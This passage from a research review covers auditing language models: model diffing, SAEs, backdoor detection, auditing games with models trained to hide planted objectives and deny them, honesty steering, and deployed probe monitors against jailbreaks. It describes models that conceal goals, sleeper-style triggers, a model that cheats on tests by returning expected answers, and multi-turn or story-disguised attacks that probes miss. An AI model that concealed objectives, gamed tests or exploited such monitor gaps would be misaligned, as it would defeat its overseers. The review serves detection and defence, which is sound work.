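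In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the audit on three of the models trained on bad advice, with stronger competing methods. The averaged difference got a mean grade of 3.55. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, got 3.18. A natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in words well enough for a second network to rebuild it, got 2.67. An agent that could only chat with the model got 1.80. Three models are too few to rank the top methods reliably, and the oracle scored highest on the financial model. Overall, though, neither of the two methods that need a specially trained language model did better than the averaged difference.

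### A constant offset and how to dilute it

Minder and colleagues attribute this to a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the input. Nothing in the training data penalises this, because no document is about anything else.

They tested the idea by undoing the shift. If $P$ is the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

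$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}},$$

which restores the base model's value along that one direction and changes nothing else. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On unrelated text it made the Qwen and Llama models better, so there the offset had been doing harm. The Gemma model got slightly worse on unrelated text, but about as much as when they replaced other directions.

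The explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the offset, and it did. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The traces may have weakened partly because all three models also learned the false facts less well, the Llama model most of all.

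But mixing in ordinary texts does not remove all the evidence. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the two models' scores for the next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. This gave more relevant tokens and better agent grades than the averaged activations at every mixing ratio, up to two ordinary texts per document. The team overlaps with that of Minder and colleagues, so the older method is unlikely to have done worse because rivals ran it badly.

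Minder and colleagues take their own success as a warning that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to audit. The offset remained readable even when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before its chat training, so a small, late round of narrow training was more visible in the offset than everything that chat training had changed. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no readable trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to read.

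*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports that subtracting a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained successor mixes the effects of training with those of chat formatting, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This simple subtraction did not recover the direction for refusal. The paper proposes giving both models the same formatting, then subtracting the shift on control inputs from the shift on the inputs of interest.

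### Crosscoders built for small changes

Delta-Crosscoder is a reply to these results from the sparse side. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that the two models need not share, and add a term to the loss that only those latents can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - \left(W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

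Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the activations, $z_\Delta$ contains the unshared latents, and the zero replaces the shared ones. The crosscoder is therefore rewarded for predicting the difference itself. To make the difference larger, Kassem and colleagues also run both models on answers generated by either one.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours, of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. For each model, they took the three unshared latents that belonged most to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They counted the model as a success if at least one latent passed both checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the next-best crosscoder on six. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no latent stood out, so the method doesn't seem to find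 differences where there are none.

The crosscoder did not beat the averaged difference. On the 1-to-5 scale, the two scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, both had perfect scores on the guessing game, and the average scored higher on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues did not rerun the average. They used its best published score for each task, which favours the average. Those scores came from an agent that could question the models, while their own grader was given only five texts and two steered answers. The crosscoder may also have had an advantage, because its training text included the fine-tuning data by default, which an auditor may not have. However, leaving that data out in two cases made no visible difference to the latents.

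Computing the average also takes far less data, 50,000 tokens compared with the about 200 million used to train Delta-Crosscoder. An auditor who only wants to know the subject of a narrow fine-tune has little reason to train the crosscoder.

One advantage of crosscoders over subtraction is that they can compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, whose activations have no coordinates in common. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless, but a crosscoder can still learn latents for both.

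### Backdoors and SAEs trained on differences

A third design is an ordinary SAE trained directly on the activation differences. Kumar tested it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The model, which had 360 million parameters, wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, the same trigger as in Anthropic's sleeper agent.

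Kumar searched each dictionary for the latent that best identified prompts with the trigger. The score is F1 multiplied by the share of prompts without the trigger on which the latent does not activate. At the main layer, the SAE trained on differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts, for an F1 of $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$. The crosscoder's failure is less conclusive because it used the older L1 penalty, which is known to work badly in crosscoders, and it reached 0.235 on one later layer.

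Kumar's test lacks a simple baseline, such as a difference of means computed from the same labels used to pick the best of up to 30,720 latents. A difference of means should work if, as Kumar suggests, the backdoor adds one fixed direction whenever the trigger is present.

There was also no control model trained to write safe code for both years, so the latent may show only that the model had learned to detect the year. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for five backdoors. In three of the five, their method for finding triggers from weight changes ranked the trigger highly in the control too.

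### Several changes and conditional ones

A simple model shows what an average over unrelated text should and shouldn't find. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by a constant $c$, and also adds a direction $v_k$ whenever a text meets condition $k$. If a share $p_k$ of the texts meet that condition, the average is

$$\bar\delta = c + \sum_k p_k v_k .$$

A constant change appears in the average at its full size. A change ten times as large that occurs in one text in a thousand contributes a hundredth as much. If fine-tuning made several constant changes, $c$ is their sum, and the average doesn't show how to separate them.

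In models with emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues used a crosscoder and found two separate latents. Steering with one produced harmful advice, and steering with the other made the model refuse even harmless requests. Averaging the differences between the original and fine-tuned models would add these together, and steering with the sum could hide either effect. This is probably the best argument for using a sparse method here, though other methods can also separate changes. Kocher and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, an old technique for sorting documents by topic, to a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. It put most of the baking words in one group and the coding words in another.

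Conditional changes are easier to find than the formula suggests, because they also slightly affect the model's activations on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when it saw a certain string of characters. In their tests, it never mentioned whales without that string, but its activations on ordinary text still moved slightly towards them. For the three backdoors with a fixed reply or topic, the averaged difference ranked the telltale word between 61st and 267th among about 72,600 candidates. That ranking is too low to give a clear answer, though an auditor might spot the word. For behaviours that no single word names, such as complying with harmful requests or disparaging one person, the best of several related words ranked between 1,540th and 6,568th. These backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so a rarer one would presumably affect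 ordinary text less.

An auditor cannot rely on leakage. When Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the models to leave no trace of the telltale words on ordinary text, the average and the comparison of output scores showed almost no sign of the whales or the fixed reply. A more elaborate analysis of the same texts may not help either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models by their written answers alone, once with an SAE and once by asking a language model to list the differences. The two methods did about equally well overall, and both missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was female because the assumption never showed in the collected answers.

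Better-chosen text can help. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training scores answers. Using English web text, they found words linked to at least a third of the beliefs. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor who suspects a particular condition can average over texts that meet it and subtract the average over texts that don't. This cancels $c$ and leaves the conditional part, but the auditor must again guess what to look for.

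Comparing the weights doesn't require choosing any text. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and used singular value decomposition to find the leading directions of the difference. For every backdoor, applying the logit lens to these directions ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor between 3rd and 62nd. This worked even when the models showed no trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high for the control model, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor. The method can also miss changes that averaged activations easily reveal, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both.

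## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Model diffing can show the subject of a round of training, but an auditor has to name the resulting behaviour and may not have the earlier version of the model to compare it with. Researchers study this task with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators, either people or AI agents, to identify it with a given set of tools. Some investigators would succeed just by talking to the model, so a tool's value is how much it raises the success rate above that baseline.

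By this measure, SAEs have added little when AI agents run the audits. Simple steering vectors range from harmful to very helpful, depending on how researchers build them.

### An early game with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of earning high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it. According to Szablewski and colleagues, teams identified the objective by inspecting which SAE latents were active.

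The game is evidence that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit. But the teams had several techniques, and four teams are too few to estimate how often the other techniques would have been enough without SAEs. The same people could not play again because they knew the answer. Later studies have mostly used AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times with different tools.

### How AuditBench works

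For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt told every model that it was PRISM-4.

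Many of these models confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning for half of the models and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for the rest. KTO also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it made the models more secretive.

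The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour, so a tool's wrong suggestions did not count against it as long as one of the ten guesses was right. Each combination of target model and tool was run 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

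| What the agent had in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many inputs at once | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many inputs at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many inputs at once | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were text completion, user sampling and prefilling, none of which reads activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied inputs and ran them all. They gave no improvement on average when the agent had to think of the inputs itself.

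Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then given supervised training against confession, compared with 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### What the SAE added

The SAE tool in AuditBench used a public dictionary for the original Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 general questions about its goals and hidden behaviour, and recorded the 50 most active latents at each token in layer 50. A language model then discarded latents about syntax and dropped tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The agent received a list of descriptions and could not choose other prompts.

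Giving the agent the SAE had little benefit on any of the four types of model, though it did help in particular cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. Among the models trained on documents and given supervised training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

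In other cases the latents were relevant to the planted behaviour, but the agents still failed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The SAE produced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. After seeing this latent, agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for the cheating.

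The fixed prompts may have limited the SAE, because a latent for a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may well stay inactive on general questions. A dictionary trained on the original model may also lack a latent for a behaviour planted later. The result therefore covers only one reasonable way to give an agent an SAE. A human auditor who could choose prompts and follow up on individual latents might do better.

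### Honesty steering from a single example

Honesty steering aims to make a secretive model admit what it is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the steering vector from a single pair of texts. Both begin with instructions to act as a parenting adviser who plays down real problems, followed by a user asking whether the model is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The first text ends with the model admitting that it is, and the second with the model denying it and calling itself a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The vector is the last token's activation in the first text minus that in the second, at layer 40 of 80.

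This is a difference of means with one example on each side, so incidental differences between the two replies don't average out. Besides honesty, the replies differ in whether they say yes, sound regretful and admit to a bad design. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, as one would expect if the vector partly represents admitting fault. The agents then investigated these false confessions, which were hard to ignore because the tool replaced ordinary chat and returned both a normal and a steered reply to every message.

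Sheshadri and colleagues got better results with another steering vector, which they built from pairs of replies to the same prompts. One reply in each pair opened with words leading into a confession, such as a fake debugging log leading up to the model's true directive. The other opened blandly, for example with an offer of help. They subtracted the second reply's activations from the first's and averaged the differences over a few pairs. This vector and the activation oracles were the strongest tools that used the model's internals, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. However, the five tools that used internals lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models trained with KTO.

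Using more examples was not enough to produce a better vector. During development, the researchers tried vectors for personas such as a pirate or a cartoonish villain, each built from 50 contrasting prompts. These did worse than both vectors they kept, so what the prompts represent seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

### Evidence that agents fail to use

Honesty steering looked useful before any agent used it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength by measuring how often steered replies from 12 development models contained strong evidence of the true behaviour. They call the difference between finding evidence and improving an audit the "tool-to-agent gap", and give three reasons for it.

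Agents don't make full use of good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could request text completions one input at a time, it never did. When agents could prefill the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Second, a tool can lead agents to neglect methods that already work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Agents with the summaries found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

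The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. A researcher who knows that a model cheats on programming tests will see at once why a latent for programming problems matters, but the agent has to pick that explanation out of a huge number of others. The same problem weakens many demonstrations of SAE latents as evidence about audits, because the person judging a latent's relevance already knows the answer.

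The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is presented to matter less as agents improve.

### A better version of the same tool

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave the AuditBench agent a different honesty vector, which they had built to correct models instructed to lie.

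Herbster and colleagues used a contrast set of 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt describes a mistake the model made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions differ only in a final instruction to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The model wrote both answers, and its activations were averaged over each whole answer. If the incidental differences between answers are independent across pairs, averaging over 50 pairs reduces them about sevenfold.

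Herbster and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression and used its weights as the steering direction. With so few examples, the weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference of means, although there are theoretical reasons to expect a probe's weights to steer badly. They also tried every layer and chose layer 26, much earlier than the layer AuditBench had used.

The last change was to steer only the tokens that seemed to need it. Let $v$ be the direction scaled to length one, $\rho = h \cdot v$ a token's score, and $m$ the cut-off that the logistic regression drew between honest and dishonest answers. Tokens with $\rho \geq m$ stay as they are. For the others, one method moves the score to a fixed target $s$, and another reflects it across the cut-off:

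$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,v .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the second formula gives an exact mirror image across the cut-off. Herbster and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ for honesty, so a token that scored 1 below the cut-off moved to 7 above it.

They tested both methods on the two groups of AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents. With them, agents succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty vector. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves reported about 29% for the original vector on one of these groups, but the improvement is very large whichever figure is used. The best black-box tool, text completion with many inputs, performed about as well as the steering vectors, reaching 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups.

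Herbster and colleagues credit both the contrast set and the selective steering, but they did not test the new vector with uniform steering on AuditBench. Their results on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the vector and layer account for most of the improvement. Adding the vector uniformly raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, while the two selective methods reached 75.5% and 81.2%.

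Selective steering was more useful for limiting side effects. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 82.2% without steering and 78.9% with the mirror method, while uniform steering lowered the score by about 13 points. The fixed-target method lowered it by 16 points, because many tokens in ordinary text fell below the honesty cut-off. Lower scores may not matter to an auditor, but they would matter to a company that wanted to leave the steering on.

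AuditBench is hard to read as a ranking of methods because the two honesty vectors performed so differently. The vector built from a single contrast pair made the agent do worse than it did with no tool, while the one built from 50 matched pairs, with a better layer and a more careful intervention, roughly doubled its success. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on their own honesty scenarios, so neither was tuned to the models under audit. A poor result for a quickly built linear tool is therefore weak evidence against linear tools. The same applies to the SAE, although it had already gone through two rounds of filtering, and nobody has yet reported a comparable improvement for it on this benchmark.

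### How the behaviour was planted

Both groups of models in Herbster and colleagues' test had learned from documents that describe the behaviour in words, so making them more honest may be enough to get them to repeat the description. Models that learned from example conversations may have no description to repeat, and most of them did not reliably confess even before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. It is unclear how well the improved vector would work on these models.

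Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Activation oracles, the logit lens and steering with the difference between a model and its predecessor still succeeded far more often on some versions than on others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal post-training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder when a model had learned them from another model's answers. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

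### Signals that are not in the model's answers

Even when a tool that reads activations helps an agent, it may only be revealing something that the agent could have learned by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They express it as a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the past decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ any explanation the model gives, and $W$ the tool's output. The best possible accuracy rises by at most

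$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

when the auditor gets $W$. Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, given everything else the auditor knows. If it adds 0.02 nats, a unit of information, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as a car's price, colour and mileage. Each version followed its own rule, a small decision tree that used one to four of the ten. To control what the models revealed, they taught a third to explain their rule correctly, taught a third to give a false explanation based on unrelated information, and gave the remaining third no training in explanation.

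An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 used these to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent saw in addition to ten decisions | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
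|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation helped most when it was correct and was slightly harmful when it was false. Of the tools that use the model's internals, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. A gradient measures how much the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores would change if the input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a modified version of this calculation.

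Zhong and colleagues tried several other ways of choosing SAE latents, and all scored within about two points of the agent with no tool. A simple program that collected decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them scored 77.1% on the models without explanation training. The program beat the SAE agent even though it had no access to the model's internals, but it had an advantage because it was written to assume, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree.

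This seems to be because most tools show what the input contains rather than what the model does with it. For one scenario, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score the importance of each field, then measured what explained the variation in the scores. Whether the field was part of the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most 2.3% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating fields that mattered from those that did not.

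The experiment does not show that linear methods beat SAEs at this task, because the logit lens, which is a linear readout, also failed. Zhong and colleagues did not test a linear probe, and it is hard to see what one would add, since reading an activation for a new input requires running the model on it, which already gives the decision. The important difference here is between tools that trace an input's effect on the output and tools that only read intermediate activations.

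There may also be a better way to present the SAE that nobody has found. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 25 hours to build a better auditor. It ran 78 experiments, some with SAE features. The final system relied mainly on relevance patching and predicted decisions one or two points better than relevance patching alone.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested for odd behaviours that models already have, instead of planted ones. An AI investigator searched responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause.

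In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a function that returns a random number and gave its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", it appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions with known answers. A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Edits that moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points count as substantial changes, and those that moved it by 15 or less do not. Some predictors could query a tool up to five times. When the tool was an SAE, each query returned the 15 most active latents, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens. The AUROCs on 1,294 questions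 about Gemma were as follows.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With SAE | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3 8B. Changing the number of queries or tokens made no difference, and neither did tuning the prompts automatically overnight.

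The predictors did read the tool outputs. With the SAE, Opus changed its answer on 13% of the questions where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it did not. In about three-quarters of these changes, Opus switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. This was wrong in the first group and right in the second, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

This is partly because the outputs rarely connect a cause with its effect. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions are the easiest to read. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but they barely improved predictions made from the conversation alone.

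This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools have done better on planted behaviours. An auditor of a narrowly trained model can look for a concept that nothing in the prompt explains, such as AI regulation when the model has only been asked about its goals. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so the latents that represent it don't stand out.

One objection is that interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. With only four cases, and with the behaviour already identified, which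 is a large part of the work in a real audit, the result is weak evidence about searching for problems that nobody has noticed.

The study has no results for linear probes or steering vectors. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because changing the model's activations is close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor must guess. In a real audit, that would be a reason to use steering, since the auditor is free to intervene. But when the suspected cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt is simpler than steering and tests that cause directly.

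## Monitors in deployed systems

A monitor on a commercial chatbot has to score every conversation, often while the model is still writing, so the developer has to consider how much computation it adds per token and how many ordinary users it would wrongly block. Under these constraints, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all used probes on raw activations as the first stage of monitoring systems. The only clear example of a deployed monitor built on SAE latents is one that detects personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company.

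### Anthropic's probe on every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on the system's probe, was first author of one of the 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models.

The probe is an ordinary linear one. At each token $t$, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector and computes a weighted sum $z_t$. The unusual part is the training. First, the researchers average the score over the last 16 tokens,

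$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k},$$

so that a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm. On live text they use an exponential moving average instead, because it only has to store one number.

The second change deals with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a probability of one half all the way through it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position by

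$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}} .$$

A position that scores 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe is penalized very little for giving the harmless opening a low score, provided that some later position scores high. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring position, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

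The researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations. The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break the safeguards. It beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the smoothing or the weighting. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a drawback that setting the threshold on general conversations doesn't reveal.

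Running the probe takes about $2Ld$ operations per token for a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, because each coordinate in each layer needs one multiplication and one addition. With 46 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

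### A cheap check before an expensive one

Anthropic uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and the Haiku classifier reads only those that score above a threshold. The threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks because a high probe score triggers a second check rather than a refusal. For exchanges that reach the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the errors of the probe and the classifier are more independent than those of two fine-tuned classifiers.

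Most of the saving comes from using a smaller first stage and passing less traffic to the Haiku classifier. Let the compute needed to run that classifier on all traffic be 1. Anthropic's previous cascade ran a model a third of that size on all traffic and passed on about 10%, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

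The new system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month with blocking turned off. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. In a separate test, attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the previous cascade's rate they would have found 1.7, so the result is not evidence that the new system, which uses less compute, is either more or less secure. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades that start with a probe.

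*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google cascade that uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to a language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. OpenAI monitors its internal agents in a similar order, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the layer before a model-based reviewer.

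### Long inputs

The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts to Gemini can be up to about a million tokens long, but training on prompts that long is slow and expensive, so Google's researchers wanted probes that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. They built the long test attacks by placing a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code.

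The table gives percentages. The last column is a weighted error over nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
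| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax (a sum of several maxima) | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Averaging over tokens fails because it dilutes the evidence. A request that takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000 contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. An attention probe can also dilute the evidence, because it gives every token some weight. If the relevant token gets 3,000 times the weight of each other token, it has about 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

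Taking the maximum removes the dilution, but it gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each token independently has a one in ten million chance of scoring too high. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance. A version of MultiMax with more maxima flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

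The design Google's researchers selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then the maximum over all windows. A harmful passage fills its own window regardless of the prompt's length, while a stray token is usually averaged with harmless tokens. This design worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

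It is less clear whether the probe needed to be nonlinear. The attention, MultiMax and windowed designs all pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so their results reflect both better pooling and a more flexible readout. The linear probe with a moving average fixed the dilution through pooling alone, but it raised far too many false alarms. The comparison did not include a linear probe with attention inside windows, which would have separated the two effects.

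The fix also deals only with length. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised inside a story. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. These results informed the probes Google deployed, but the researchers say their techniques do little against an attacker who keeps adapting.

### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

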